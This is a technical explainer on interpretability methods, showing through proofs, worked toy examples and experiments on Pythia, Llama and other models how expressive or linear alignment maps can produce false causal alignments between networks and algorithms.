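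Pimentel and colleagues had already proved a similar result for probes. The inverse map allows an unrestricted alignment map to pass interchange interventions too, even though these look like a much harder test because the frozen later layers still have to produce the right output.

### Five assumptions

Theorem 1 says that any algorithm is an input-restricted distributed abstraction of any network, provided that:

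1. The inputs are countable, meaning that someone could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on, even if the list never ends.
2. Every layer gives different inputs different hidden states, so no layer loses information about the input. Mathematicians call such a function injective.
3. Every output is reachable from every layer. For each possible output, some hidden state makes the rest of the network prefer that output to all others.
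4. The algorithm fits into the network. Each intermediate variable gets one coordinate, in a later layer than the variables it depends on, and every layer has at least one coordinate left over.
5. The network gives the right output on every input.

None of these assumptions requires the network to compute anything like the algorithm's intermediate variables.

The first assumption holds for text, because we can list all finite strings in order of length, and for digital images, because there are only finitely many of a given size. The inputs to the hierarchical equality task in Sutter and colleagues' experiments are vectors of real numbers. These are uncountable in theory, but a computer can represent only finitely many of them.

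The fourth mainly rules out algorithms that are too long for the network. An algorithm with a chain of 20 variables, each computed from the one before, needs a network with at least 20 layers. The fifth is necessary because swapping an input into itself changes nothing, so no map can correct a wrong answer on that input.

### Four inputs and two hidden units

The rotated AND network is small enough to show the whole construction. Its inputs $p$ and $q$ are 0 or 1, and it outputs True if $h_1 + h_2$ exceeds 1.8. A roundabout algorithm for the same task stores whether $p = q$ in a variable $E$, then outputs True if $E$ is True and $p$ is 1. The algorithm is correct on all four inputs, although the network only adds up its inputs with different weights and never checks whether they are equal.

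No linear map can align the two. With (1, 1) as the base, $h_1 + h_2$ is 1.88. Under a linear map, a source of (0, 1) lowers this sum by some amount $\alpha$, a source of (1, 0) lowers it by some amount $\beta$, and a source of (0, 0) lowers it by $\alpha + \beta$. The first two sources have $E$ False, so the output must become False, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ must each be at least 0.08. The source (0, 0) has $E$ True, so the output must stay True. This requires $\alpha + \beta$ to be less than 0.08, but it is at least 0.16.

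For an unrestricted map, we start by numbering the inputs and using the number for both new coordinates:

| Input $(p, q)$ | Hidden state | New coordinates | $E$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | (0, 0) | (1, 1) | True |
| 0, 1 | (−0.34, 0.94) | (2, 2) | False |
| 1, 0 | (0.94, 0.34) | (3, 3) | False |
| 1, 1 | (0.60, 1.28) | (4, 4) | True |

We assign the first coordinate to $E$ and leave the second unassigned. We can look up the value of $E$ from the first coordinate, where 1 and 4 mean True and 2 and 3 mean False.

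Now let the base be (1, 0) and the source (0, 0). Swapping the first coordinate gives (1, 3). No input produces this combination, because every input gives two equal coordinates, so we can still choose which hidden state it stands for. The algorithm takes $E$ = True from the source and $p$ = 1 from the base, so it outputs True. The hidden state's entries must therefore add up to more than 1.8, so we choose (1, 3).

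With (0, 1) as the source instead, the swap gives (2, 3) and the algorithm outputs False. We can negate both numbers and choose the hidden state (−2, −3), whose sum is well below 1.8. The same rule covers all 12 combinations of different inputs. Each cell below shows the hidden state after the swap and the network's output.

| Base | Source 0, 0 | Source 0, 1 | Source 1, 0 | Source 1, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
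| **0, 0** | (0, 0) False | (−2, −1) False | (−3, −1) False | (−4, −1) False |
| **0, 1** | (−1, −2) False | (−0.34, 0.94) False | (−3, −2) False | (−4, −2) False |
| **1, 0** | (1, 3) True | (−2, −3) False | (0.94, 0.34) False | (4, 3) True |
| **1, 1** | (1, 4) True | (−2, −4) False | (−3, −4) False | (0.60, 1.28) True |

Every output matches the algorithm's, so IIA is 100%.

The map must also be defined on the rest of the plane. We can let it swap 13 pairs of points and leave every other point where it is. Four of the swaps pair a real hidden state with its new coordinates, such as (0, 0) with (1, 1). The other nine pair a point, such as (2, 3), with its negative. Applying the map twice returns every point to where it started, so the map is invertible.

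To match a different algorithm, we only need to change the pattern of signs. For example, if we change the signs in four cells, the network matches an algorithm that stores $q$ instead of $E$. There are $2^{12} = 4{,}096$ ways to choose the outputs of the 12 off-diagonal cells, and each has a map that produces it. The network determines only the outputs of the four diagonal cells, and we worked out the other 12 from the algorithm and built them into the inverse map.

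### The proof, layer by layer

Sutter and colleagues do the same for a network of any size, starting at the input and constructing a map for each layer in turn. A layer that holds none of the algorithm's variables keeps its ordinary coordinates. For any other layer, the construction goes like this:

1. List every hidden state that can arrive at the layer, from any input and after any swaps in earlier layers. This list is countable because the inputs are.
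2. Give each state on the list new coordinates, so that no two states share a value in any coordinate. Each coordinate then identifies the whole state by itself. Because the layers lose no information, it also reveals the input and the values of all earlier variables.
3. List the combinations that swaps in this layer can create. A combination with coordinates from different states can't match any of the coordinates from step 2, where one coordinate determines all the others. The inverse map is therefore still free to send it anywhere.
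4. Work out what the algorithm outputs for each combination. The swapped coordinates give the new values of the variables. The leftover coordinate, which no swap ever touches, still identifies the base.
5. Send each combination to a hidden state that isn't on the first list and that makes the later layers produce this output. Never use the same hidden state twice.

Step 5 works only if there are enough suitable hidden states. By the third assumption, at least one state gives the desired output the highest probability. Call this probability $m_1$ and the runner-up's $m_2$. The desired output stays on top as long as the probabilities change by less than

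$$\frac{m_1 - m_2}{2}.$$

If the two highest probabilities are 0.6 and 0.3, for example, the output stays the same as long as each probability changes by less than 0.15. Neural networks are continuous functions, so a small enough change in the hidden state keeps the probabilities within this limit. All the states in a small ball around the original state therefore give the same output.

The ball contains uncountably many states, so no numbered list could include them all. Removing the countable list from step 1 still leaves uncountably many, and step 3 produces only countably many combinations, so there are always enough states left for them. The last step extends the map to the rest of the space, as the exchange of pairs did in the plane.

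Step 2 labels hidden states much as Putnam labeled the states of his rock. Step 5 prevents interventions from exposing the labels, because the inverse map can treat each swap separately.

### Do hidden states keep the whole input?

The second assumption can fail. The hand-built network for hierarchical equality maps both (0, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0, 0) to the hidden state (0, 0, 0, 0), so its first layer loses the value of $x_1$. Under the rival algorithm that stores a copy of $x_1$, with (0, 0, 1, 1) as the base, swapping in the value from the source (0, 0, 0, 0) should leave the output True, and swapping in the value from (1, 1, 0, 0) should make it False. Because both sources have the same hidden state, the two swaps produce the same output under any map, and at least one must fail. A network that discards information is therefore incompatible with some algorithms, however flexible the map.

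Transformers can preserve information about their inputs even though they use layer normalization, which subtracts a vector's mean and rescales the result, so that (1, 2, 3) and (2, 4, 6) become the same vector. This is possible because a transformer block adds its result to the original state instead of replacing it, and because the inputs are sequences of tokens rather than arbitrary vectors.

In their Theorem 2, Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer with random weights almost surely gives different inputs different states in every layer. "Almost surely" means with probability 1. The argument for an MLP block shows why. Suppose the states $h$ and $h'$ differ before the block, which adds $Wm$ to the first and $Wm'$ to the second, where $m$ and $m'$ are the activations of the block's last hidden layer. If $m = m'$, the block adds the same vector to both and they stay different. Otherwise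 $m$ and $m'$ differ in some entry $i$, and the first entries of the two results are equal only if

$$W_{1i}\,(m_i - m'_i) = h'_1 - h_1 + \sum_{j \neq i} W_{1j}\,(m'_j - m_j).$$

With the other weights fixed, only one value of $W_{1i}$ satisfies this equation. A weight drawn from a continuous distribution has zero probability of taking that value. There are countably many pairs of inputs, and the union of countably many events with probability zero also has probability zero.

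This theorem applies only before training and covers the states at all token positions together, whereas researchers often patch a single position. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) extends the result to trained models and to the last token's state alone. It shows that, for prompts up to some maximum length, the weights that give two different prompts the same last-token state have zero volume in the space of all possible weights. A step of gradient descent can't shrink a region with positive volume to zero volume, so training has zero probability of causing such a collision. The proof requires smooth activation functions, which excludes ReLU, and a finite number of training steps.

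Consistent with this, they found no collisions when they compared the last-token states of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, in six language models. The closest pair in Llama-3.1-8B was 0.001 apart in the first layer and 0.62 apart in the last. They also exactly recovered 100 prompts, each 20 tokens long, from GPT-2 small's hidden states at every position in one layer. Someone could still construct a collision, for example by giving two tokens the same vector.

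Theorem 2 doesn't cover the small ReLU networks that Sutter and colleagues trained on hierarchical equality, so they checked one directly and found that no two of 1.28 million inputs produced the same state. However, states for inputs with the same answer had become very close together. The smallest distance between any two states fell from about 0.085 at the input to 0.0003 in the third layer, where states with different answers were still at least 0.09 apart. The proof works with any difference between states, however small, but it may be hard to learn a map that uses such small differences.

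These results concern states that real inputs produce. As *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) explains, language models are invertible only in this input-restricted sense, and arbitrary vectors can still collide. This matters when an algorithm has variables in several layers, because the later layers must then keep patched states distinct too. It should usually be possible in step 5 to choose states that avoid collisions, but the injectivity theorems don't guarantee it.

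### Can the network reach every output?

The softmax bottleneck is the best-known reason the third assumption might fail. A language model computes its logits by multiplying the final hidden state by a matrix. Because the model has far more tokens than hidden dimensions, it can't produce every possible probability distribution over the tokens. Theorem 1 doesn't require every distribution, but it does require each output to be the most probable one for some hidden state.

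Some tokens can be unable to come first for any hidden state. In a model with one hidden dimension $h$ and three tokens whose logits are $-h$, $0$ and $h$, the middle token never has the highest logit alone, because one of the other two is positive unless $h$ is 0, when all three tie. With two dimensions, we could arrange the tokens' weight vectors around a circle, and each token would have the highest logit for a state pointing in its vector's direction. *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) accordingly treats the bottleneck as a limit on probabilities rather than on which token can come first.

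In *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice* (2022), Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez tested 150 models for tokens that can never be the top prediction. They found them in 13 of 143 translation models and in none of seven language models. These tokens were all noisy and infrequent. An algorithm for indirect object identification only outputs names, so such tokens are unlikely to stop the theorem from applying to it.

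The assumption also has to hold for earlier layers. Jiang and Haghtalab (2025), in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, prove that the standard transformer block can produce any output vector if its input can be any vector. Such a block computes $x + f(\mathrm{LN}(x))$, where LN is layer normalization and $f$ is attention or an MLP. To reach a target $y$, we need an $x$ with

$$x = y - f(\mathrm{LN}(x)).$$

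Layer normalization keeps its output within fixed bounds, so $f(\mathrm{LN}(x))$ is bounded too. The right-hand side therefore always lies within some fixed distance of $y$, so it maps a large enough ball around $y$ into itself. Since it is also continuous, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that it maps some point to itself, and that point is the $x$ we need. Plain MLPs and plain softmax attention don't have this guarantee because they lack the added $x$ and the normalization.

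The assumption can still fail at some token positions. In a transformer's last layer, for instance, the state at an earlier position has no effect on the next token, so no alignment map can make a patch there change the answer. The theorem therefore applies to the layer as a whole but not to every position where a researcher might intervene.

### Finite precision

Computers store numbers with finite precision, so the distinction between countable and uncountable sets doesn't literally apply to them. Rounding could also merge states that are distinct in the theorems. Nikolaou and colleagues rounded the weights of several models to 8 and 4 bits and found no collisions. Von Strauss (2025) instead rounded the activations in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, which restricts the hidden states directly. No prompts collided at 8 bits, but a small number did at 4 bits, mostly in deeper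 layers.

Step 2 of the proof fails more clearly, because a single coordinate can't identify every input. A 16-bit number has at most 65,536 possible values, while Llama-3.1-8B has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so one coordinate couldn't distinguish even all the one-token prompts.

The remedy is to give each variable more coordinates. A hidden state with 4,096 entries of 16 bits has up to $2^{65{,}536}$ possible values. There are about $2^{17K}$ prompts of $K$ tokens, so there are about $2^{34K}$ pairs of a base and a source. By this rough count, every pair can have its own state for prompts of up to about 1,900 tokens. A real experiment tests only a tiny fraction of these pairs. Finite precision therefore breaks the proof as written, but it does little to rule out the kind of map that the proof describes.

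### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem shows only that a suitable map exists. To construct it, someone would need to know the network's hidden state for every input and its response to every patched state. Sutter and colleagues call this a form of extreme overfitting and say the theorem doesn't guarantee that gradient descent could learn such a map from limited data.

The map also needn't be smooth. The map for the AND network sends (0, 0) to (1, 1) but leaves (0.001, 0) where it is. Requiring smoothness wouldn't rule out false alignments. In two or more dimensions, a smooth invertible map can move any finite set of points to any other set of the same size, so a smooth map could reproduce the same table of 16 swaps. With many closely packed inputs, the map would have to bend very sharply, which should make it harder to learn.

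The theorem also doesn't cover new inputs. Suppose the AND network receives (0, 0.9), a noisy version of (0, 1), and correctly outputs False. The hidden state is (−0.31, 0.85), which the map leaves unchanged because it isn't one of the exchanged points. Swapping its first coordinate into the base (1, 0) gives (−0.31, 3), which the inverse map also leaves unchanged. The sum is 2.69, so the network outputs True. The same swap with the exact source (0, 1) gave False, as the algorithm requires.

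Simple maps can also fail on new inputs. *A Small Foundational Puzzle for Causal Theories of Mechanistic Interpretability* describes a model with two inputs whose output depends only on the first. If the two inputs are always equal during testing, an abstraction that attributes the output to the second input passes the tests but fails on (1, 0). A commenter replied that any abstraction faces this risk, because another model could agree on all the tested inputs and differ on the next one. Testing on new inputs is therefore useful for any class of maps, but it can't replace assumptions about which inputs matter.

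The theorem also covers only input-restricted interventions, and the proof places no constraint on what happens after any others.

The proof doesn't apply to untrained networks, because they don't solve the task, but the construction nearly covers them. For example, if we raise the AND network's threshold from 1.8 to 5, it never outputs True on a real input. Hidden states with a sum above 5 still exist, so another map can produce the right output for all 12 swaps between different inputs. Only swapping (1, 1) into itself fails, so IIA is 15 out of 16, or 94%.

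In general, the network's own mistakes affect only the pairs whose base and source are the same input, which make up $1/N$ of all pairs when there are $N$ inputs. Even a network that is wrong on every input could reach an IIA of $1 - 1/N$, or 99.9% with 1,000 inputs, if its layers keep the inputs distinct and can reach every output. This makes the high scores that Sutter and colleagues later found on untrained networks, using learned maps, less surprising than the fifth assumption suggests.

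## Expressive maps fitted to untrained and incapable networks

The theorem proves that false alignments exist, but gradient descent might never find them. Researchers can check whether it does by fitting an alignment map to a network that can't be implementing the algorithm, such as one with random weights. If IIA is high anyway, it doesn't reflect anything the network has learned. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) compares such results to a neuroscience study that put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it pictures of people. Standard analyses found regions of the salmon's brain that seemed to predict social emotions.

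### Early warnings from linear maps

Geiger and colleagues found that even a rotation can beat chance on a random network if the network is wide enough. According to the blog post *Sanity Checks for Distributed Alignment Search*, their IIA on hierarchical equality reached 64% when the hidden layer was 256 times as wide as the input. The post also reports a test on BERT, where IIA was 95% for the trained model and 36% to 39% for one with random weights. DAS evidently found no alignment in the random model, although it is unclear why the scores fell below the 50% expected by chance.

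Wu and colleagues had found that DAS could make a random model say "dog" or "give". Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024), in *CausalGym*, turned this into a control task for interventions, modeled on the control tasks for probes. They used 29 grammatical tasks and Pythia, a family of language models that differ in size but share the same training data. In one task, the base "The author near the senators" should continue with "is", and the source "The authors near the senators" with "are". They patched a single direction in the residual stream and measured the effect as

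$$\log\left(\frac{p(y_b)}{p(y_s)} \cdot \frac{p^*(y_s)}{p^*(y_b)}\right),$$

where $y_b$ and $y_s$ are the right continuations for the base and the source, and $p$ and $p^*$ are the model's probabilities before and after the patch. A patch with no effect scores 0. If "is" is eight times as likely as "are" before the patch, and "are" is eight times as likely as "is" afterwards, the score is $\log 64 = 4.2$.

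The control task replaces the two continuations with "dog" and "give". In a task about gender, for example, a patch that should change "he" to "she" must now change "dog" to "give". Selectivity is the effect on the real task minus the effect on the control task.

| Pythia model | Effect, DAS | Effect, linear probe | Selectivity, DAS | Selectivity, linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | 3.94 | 1.16 | 1.84 | 1.38 |
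| 410M | 10.24 | 3.69 | 3.96 | 4.20 |
| 1B | 10.74 | 3.66 | 3.34 | 4.24 |
| 6.9B | 9.95 | 3.42 | 2.48 | 3.79 |

Patches along DAS directions had about three times the effect of patches along probe directions, but were less selective in models with 160 million or more parameters. DAS trains on the model's outputs, so it can search for a direction that promotes "give". A probe only learns to separate the two kinds of sentence, so it finds the same direction for both tasks. Arora and colleagues concluded that access to the outputs explains much of DAS's advantage. DAS also found effects in the untrained 1B model. Each patch used only one direction, the smallest possible linear subspace.

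### A map that can do the computing

In their 2025 paper, Sutter and colleagues tested much more flexible maps, comparing three classes. The identity map leaves the hidden state unchanged and assigns each variable to a group of neurons. They chose each group by adding one neuron at a time. The linear map is an orthogonal matrix, as in DAS. The non-linear map is a reversible residual network (RevNet), introduced by Gomez and colleagues in 2017.

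Each RevNet layer splits its input into two halves, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and computes

$$y_1 = x_1 + F(x_2), \qquad y_2 = x_2 + G(y_1).$$

$F$ and $G$ are small neural networks. They don't need to be invertible, because we can undo the layer by subtracting what it added:

$$x_2 = y_2 - G(y_1), \qquad x_1 = y_1 - F(x_2).$$

A RevNet is therefore always a legitimate alignment map, and it becomes more expressive with more layers or with a larger $F$ and $G$.

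A toy example shows how such a map can supply a computation that the network lacks. Suppose a network's task is to output whether a number $x$ from 1 to 4 is even. Its hidden state is $(0, x)$, and it outputs True if the first entry exceeds 0.5, so it always outputs False and is right half the time. The algorithm computes whether $x$ is even, stores the result in a variable, and outputs that variable.

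Suppose a single RevNet layer has an $F$ that returns 1 for even numbers and 0 for odd ones, and a $G$ that is always 0. The new coordinates are $(F(x), x)$, and we assign the first to the variable. With base 3 and source 2, the swap gives (1, 3). The inverse subtracts $F(3) = 0$, so the hidden state is (1, 3) and the network outputs True, as the algorithm predicts.

This map gets 12 of the 16 pairs right, an IIA of 75%, while the best rotation gets 9. The map fails when the base and the source are both even, because the inverse subtracts the 1 that the swap brought in. A deeper map could fix two of those four failures. In the other two, the base and the source are the same number, so the swap changes nothing under any map. $F$ computes whether a number is even, which the network never does.

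### Hierarchical equality

Sutter and colleagues trained a three-layer network with 16 units per layer to over 99% accuracy on hierarchical equality. They then fitted maps for three algorithms: the tree algorithm, the version of it that stores only $E_1$, and the algorithm that copies $x_1$. They trained each map on 1.28 million interventions and measured IIA on 10,000 new ones.

With linear maps, IIA for the two equality algorithms fell substantially by the third layer, much as in the original DAS experiments. This suggests that the network computes the equalities early and has merged them into an answer by then. With a ten-layer RevNet, however, IIA was close to 100% in every layer, so the method could no longer locate the equalities. These figures are the best of ten runs, so a typical RevNet may do worse.

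They also fitted maps to the first layer at different stages of the network's training. With the largest RevNet, the best of five runs exceeded 80% IIA before training started, although DAS had found nothing in random networks this small. Simpler maps reached similar IIA as training went on. In untrained networks, alignments were easier to find in later layers, perhaps because those layers are closer to the output.

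A second task is a better test, because the researchers knew which algorithm each network used. The input is three pairs of objects, and the answer is True if the middle pair matches and at least one other pair does. One algorithm, And-Or, stores whether the middle pair matches and whether either outer pair matches, and outputs True if both hold. The other, And-Or-And, stores whether the first two pairs both match and whether the last two both match, and outputs True if either holds. Sutter and colleagues trained one network to store the variables of And-Or-And in its second layer, and another to store those of And-Or.

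With linear maps, the right algorithm had higher IIA in both networks. In the And-Or-And network, IIA in the second layer was essentially perfect for And-Or-And and about 75% for And-Or. In the And-Or network, it was perfect for And-Or and about 65% for And-Or-And. With RevNets, the difference almost disappeared in the And-Or-And network, and both algorithms scored 100% in the And-Or network.

This is the clearest evidence that a RevNet can hide a real difference between networks. It is weaker evidence for linear maps, because training had put each variable in its own group of neurons, which made the right alignment linear by construction.

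### Language models that can't do the task

For indirect object identification, Sutter and colleagues used Pythia models with 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, of which only the two larger ones learn the task. The researchers fitted each map to the middle layer with a million interventions and gave the algorithm's variable for name order half of the hidden state's dimensions. They considered only the first tokens of the two names in the sentence as outputs, so the map just has to give the right name a higher score than the other. This is much easier than making it the most likely of all tokens.

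A RevNet reached 100% IIA on the untrained model at every size. It also aligned the algorithm with the fully trained 31M and 70M models, but less accurately.

More expressive maps reached high IIA earlier in training. The 410M model starts to learn the task at around step 3,000, but an eight-layer RevNet had near-perfect IIA throughout, including at step 0. A four-layer RevNet did almost as well but dipped at step 1,000, possibly because the model was then mostly predicting common words and ignoring context, so changes to the hidden state had little effect. RevNets with one or two layers reached 100% only later in training. Linear maps came close to 100% only in the fully trained model, and their IIA rose roughly in line with the model's accuracy.

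The linear results look the most sensible, since we expect IIA to be low before a model can do the task. Sutter and colleagues share this intuition but say they can't justify it formally. In 2026, Sutter and colleagues described false alignments that arise with linear maps too.

### Separate evidence from the theorem

The theorem assumes that the network solves the task. The untrained networks and the two small Pythia models do not, so these results are evidence separate from the theorem.

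A perfect IIA on such a network is also suspicious. Suppose the base and the source have the same name order, so the variable has the same value in both. Swapping it doesn't change the algorithm's output, which is still the right name. An untrained model picks the wrong name about half the time, so to score 100% the swap has to correct those answers. If the map had only located a variable that the model already used, replacing its value with the same value would not have changed the answer.

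The experiments show more than the theorem in one respect. The theorem's map could memorize every input, whereas the RevNets were trained on a limited sample and still had high IIA on inputs outside it. But the RevNets failed with some algorithms, while the theorem's maps would succeed with all of them.

### Alignments that the maps could not learn

The main exception is the algorithm that copies $x_1$, whose IIA stayed near 50% with all three kinds of map. This network gave every sampled input its own hidden state, so missing information doesn't seem to be the cause. The RevNet's IIA stayed below 55% even on its training data. When Sutter and colleagues cut the training set from 1.28 million interventions to 1,000, training IIA rose above 99%, so the RevNet was large enough to memorize the smaller set but not to learn a rule that covered the larger one.

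Training probably made this harder. To swap $x_1$, a map has to distinguish inputs that have the same values of $E_1$ and $E_2$, and the trained network placed the hidden states of some of those inputs very close together. Consistent with this, some alignment with the copying algorithm appeared during the first half of training, especially in the third layer, and then faded.

The small Pythia models were harder to align after training than before it. Sutter and colleagues suggest this may be because small models saturate late in training, when their hidden states come to point in similar directions, which makes the information in them harder to reach. It can therefore be easier to find a false alignment for an untrained network than for a trained one.

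Other failures probably come from the search for a map. The researchers repeated the experiment on five more versions of the 410M model, each trained from a different random seed. One never learned the task. Another learned it, but they found no good alignment even with a RevNet, and they suspect they hadn't trained the map well enough. The loss often stayed flat for a long time and then fell suddenly. For the untrained 31M model, it fell after about 6,000 of roughly 7,800 steps. Anyone who had stopped after one pass through the data, at about 3,900 steps, would have concluded that this model had no alignment with the algorithm. The smaller models also needed 64-bit precision for the maps to train properly. A low IIA with an expressive map is therefore weak evidence that a model doesn't align with an algorithm.

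In the main experiments, the test sentences were new but could contain names from the training sentences. When Sutter and colleagues used separate sets of names for training and testing, they could no longer align the algorithm with the untrained 410M model, even with a RevNet. On the trained model, the RevNet still reached 100% IIA on new names, and the linear map scored reasonably high. Their main text describes a general failure on new names, but the detailed results show it only for the untrained model.

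A plausible reason for the difference is that an untrained model represents each name by a random vector, so learning how to raise the score of "Mary" reveals nothing about "Juana". A trained model processes all names with the same components, such as the name mover heads in GPT-2 small, so a map that controls these components should work for any name.

Testing on new names exposed a false alignment that testing on new sentences had missed, much as new prices and wording exposed those in the random version of Alpaca. But Sutter and colleagues report this test only for the 410M model. The trained 31M and 70M models are harder cases because they may process different names with some of the same mechanisms, even though they can't do the task. If a RevNet fitted to one of them also worked on new names, such a test would not be enough to rule out false alignments.

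## False alignments found with linear maps

Two papers from November 2026 show that going back to linear maps, the simplest response to the RevNet results, can also produce misleading alignments. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter and colleagues give conditions under which a linear map can align a network with an algorithm it doesn't follow, and they find such alignments in language models. Tanyel and Ayvaz study DAS with a single direction and show that patching this direction usually changes a model's output more than copying the entire hidden state does.

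### Making gender control the verb

A competent language model continues "The key next to the counter" with "is" and "The keys next to the counter" with "are". The subject's gender should make no difference. An incorrect algorithm might instead output "is" after a masculine subject and "are" after a feminine one.

Sutter and colleagues imagine adding one neuron to a layer of such a model. The neuron is −1 for masculine subjects and 1 for feminine ones. It has no outgoing weights, so the model behaves as before. The layer already has a direction that controls whether the verb is singular or plural, and an alignment map can combine that direction with the new neuron.

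To put numbers on this, write the relevant part of the hidden state as $(a, n)$, where $a$ is the new neuron and $n$ is the position along the number direction. Suppose $n$ is −1 for singular subjects and 1 for plural ones, and the model says "are" when $n$ is above 0. The base "The man next to the counter" has the state (−1, −1), and the source "The woman next to the counter" has the state (1, −1). Now use the linear map

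$$z_1 = a, \qquad z_2 = n - a.$$

The base becomes (−1, 0) and the source becomes (1, −2). Replacing the base's $z_1$ with the source's gives (1, 0), which maps back to $a = 1$ and $n = 1$. The model now outputs "are", although it outputs "is" after each original sentence. The patched state doesn't look unusual, because "The women next to the counter" would produce the same state.

The neuron's direction is a discriminative direction, meaning that a gap along it separates inputs with some feature from all other inputs. The number direction is a steering direction, meaning that a large enough push along it predictably changes the output. A parasite feature is a false alignment that turns differences along a discriminative direction into pushes along an unrelated steering direction. Parasite features don't require an extra neuron in real models, which often have directions that separate inputs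 by features irrelevant to the task.

### When a linear map can do this

Unlike a rotation, an invertible linear map can read a difference along one direction and write it along another. Sutter and colleagues prove their theorem by choosing the two directions separately. Let $\psi_D$ be the discriminative direction and $\psi_S$ the steering direction, both of length 1. If they are perpendicular, the patched state is

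$$h = h_b + \big(\psi_D \cdot (h_s - h_b)\big)\,(\psi_D + \lambda\,\psi_S).$$

The number $\lambda$ sets how far a difference in the feature moves the state along the steering direction. In the example above, $\lambda = 1$.

If the base and the source differ in the feature, the push has to change the output. Suppose inputs with the feature lie above $\delta_D$ along $\psi_D$ and the others lie below $-\delta_D$, so inputs from different classes are more than $2\delta_D$ apart. Suppose also that the output depends reliably on the steering direction beyond $\pm\delta_S$, and that no natural state lies further than $\varepsilon_{\max}$ from zero along that direction. Then a push of $\varepsilon_{\max} + \delta_S$ is always enough to change the output.

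If the base and the source share the feature, the push must not change the output. Let $\varepsilon_{\text{spread}}$ be the largest difference along $\psi_D$ within a class, and $\varepsilon_{\text{gap}}$ the smallest distance from a natural state to a steering threshold. The push is at most $\lambda\varepsilon_{\text{spread}}$, which has to stay below $\varepsilon_{\text{gap}}$. Some value of $\lambda$ meets both requirements if

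$$\frac{\varepsilon_{\text{gap}}}{\varepsilon_{\text{spread}}} > \frac{\varepsilon_{\max} + \delta_S}{2\,\delta_D}.$$

For instance, suppose the gender neuron varies between 0.95 and 1.05 in size, with $\delta_D = 0.9$ and $\delta_S = 0.1$, and $n$ stays at −1. The left side is 0.9/0.1 = 9 and the right side is 1.1/1.8 ≈ 0.61, so any $\lambda$ between 0.61 and 9 works. The theorem also covers non-perpendicular directions, as long as they aren't parallel.

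Like the 2025 proof, this one assumes that the network already gives the algorithm's answer on ordinary inputs, although the theorem doesn't state this. The motivating example doesn't meet that assumption. Patching "The woman next to the counter" into itself changes nothing, so the model still outputs "is" while the algorithm outputs "are". The map gives the right output for three of the four combinations of genders, an IIA of 75%. The theorem therefore fits tasks the model can do, such as addition, better than it fits this example.

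Rotations need stricter conditions because they can't amplify a difference. Patching along the direction halfway between the neuron and the number direction moves $n$ by only half the difference in gender. This takes the man's state to (0, 0), on the boundary between "is" and "are". The neuron's scale is arbitrary because nothing in the model uses it. If its values were −3 and 3 instead of −1 and 1, the same patch would give $n = 2$ and the model would output "are". Sutter and colleagues prove that a rotation can find a parasite feature if $\delta_D > \varepsilon_{\max} + \delta_S$ and the variation within each class is small enough.

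### Searching real models

For their experiments, Sutter and colleagues used a map only slightly more flexible than a rotation. It rotates the hidden state as DAS does, then applies an invertible 2 × 2 matrix to the first two coordinates and swaps the first of them. In the version they trained, the matrix adds three adjustable numbers, which are enough to let the map read along one direction in a plane and write along another.

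They trained this map on Pythia-1B to make the subject's gender control the verb's number, patching the last token of the subject. On new sentences, it had a strong effect and outperformed a rotation. They measured effects with the log odds ratio of Arora and colleagues, where a score of 2.5 means that the patch multiplied the odds of the intended verb over the other one by about 12. The extra matrix wasn't always necessary. In GPT-2 Medium, the best layer scored 2.53 with a rotation and 2.46 with the more flexible map. In Qwen2-1.5B, the best scores were 2.03 with a rotation and 2.83 with the more flexible map.

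No researcher would propose that a model chooses verbs by gender, so this false alignment is harmless. The other case is more troubling because it involves the addition method children learn at school. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, proposed that language models add two-digit numbers by computing a carry variable, which is 1 if the ones digits add up to more than 9 and 0 otherwise. The carry is 1 for 27 + 64 = 91 and 0 for 18 + 11 = 29. If models add this way, replacing the carry in 27 + 64 with the one from 18 + 11 should lower the tens digit by one and give 81.

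Llama-3.1-8B gets over 99% of these problems right, but rotations could not locate a carry variable in it. *MIB* raised the possibility that the models it tested have no such variable. The map with the extra matrix found an alignment, which worked best in layer 20. A researcher could easily conclude from this that the model has a carry variable and that rotations were too restrictive to find it.

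The most convincing evidence against that conclusion is that the map also worked for "carry" variables that no sensible method of addition would have. Sutter and colleagues retrained it so that swapping the carry would change the answer by some number $n$ from 1 to 9 instead of by 10. With $n = 3$, for example, the patch should turn 91 into 88. The map was at least 96.6% accurate for every $n$, so its success with 10 is very weak evidence of a real carry.

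They also moved the states of randomly chosen prompts to points all over the learned plane and recorded how the output changed. Prompts with and without a carry formed two separate clusters along one diagonal, but both clusters lay in a region where the output stayed the same. To change the answer by 10, they had to move the state along the other diagonal. The map for gender and verbs had the same structure. In contrast, when they trained the map on ordinary number agreement in Pythia-1B, singular subjects lay in the region that produces singular verbs and plural subjects in the region that produces plural verbs, so moving a state from one group toward the other also moved it toward the change in output.

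Finally, they deleted the learned plane from Llama's hidden state at layer 20. Accuracy on addition fell from 99.1% to 98.8%, compared with an average of 99.12% after deleting random planes. About 45% of two-digit sums involve a carry, so the model should have made far more mistakes if it depended on this plane for the carry. The result isn't conclusive, because later layers can compensate for a deletion. But it fits the earlier finding by Feucht and colleagues that Llama-3.1-8B does its addition at layer 18, which would leave little use for a carry at layer 20.

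Testing on new words doesn't reliably expose a false alignment. Sutter and colleagues gave Llama reviews such as "The concert was impressive and rewarding" and trained the map to make the subject control the sentiment, with entertainment as positive and food as negative. Patching from a sentence about breakfast into one about a concert should then push the model toward "negative", even though both sentences are positive. On nouns and adjectives absent from training, the patch made the intended label 37 times as likely relative to the other. Unlike the untrained model whose false alignment failed on new names, a trained model has general directions for topics and for sentiment, so a map that joins them also works on new words.

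### What counts as unrelated

Parasite features resemble the dormant pathways that Makelov and colleagues found, but Sutter and colleagues define them more broadly. The discriminative direction can carry information the model uses for something else, instead of lying in a null space, and the steering direction can be active on ordinary inputs. The null-space test would miss such a case. A search for divergent representations might also miss it, because the patched state can land where natural states lie.

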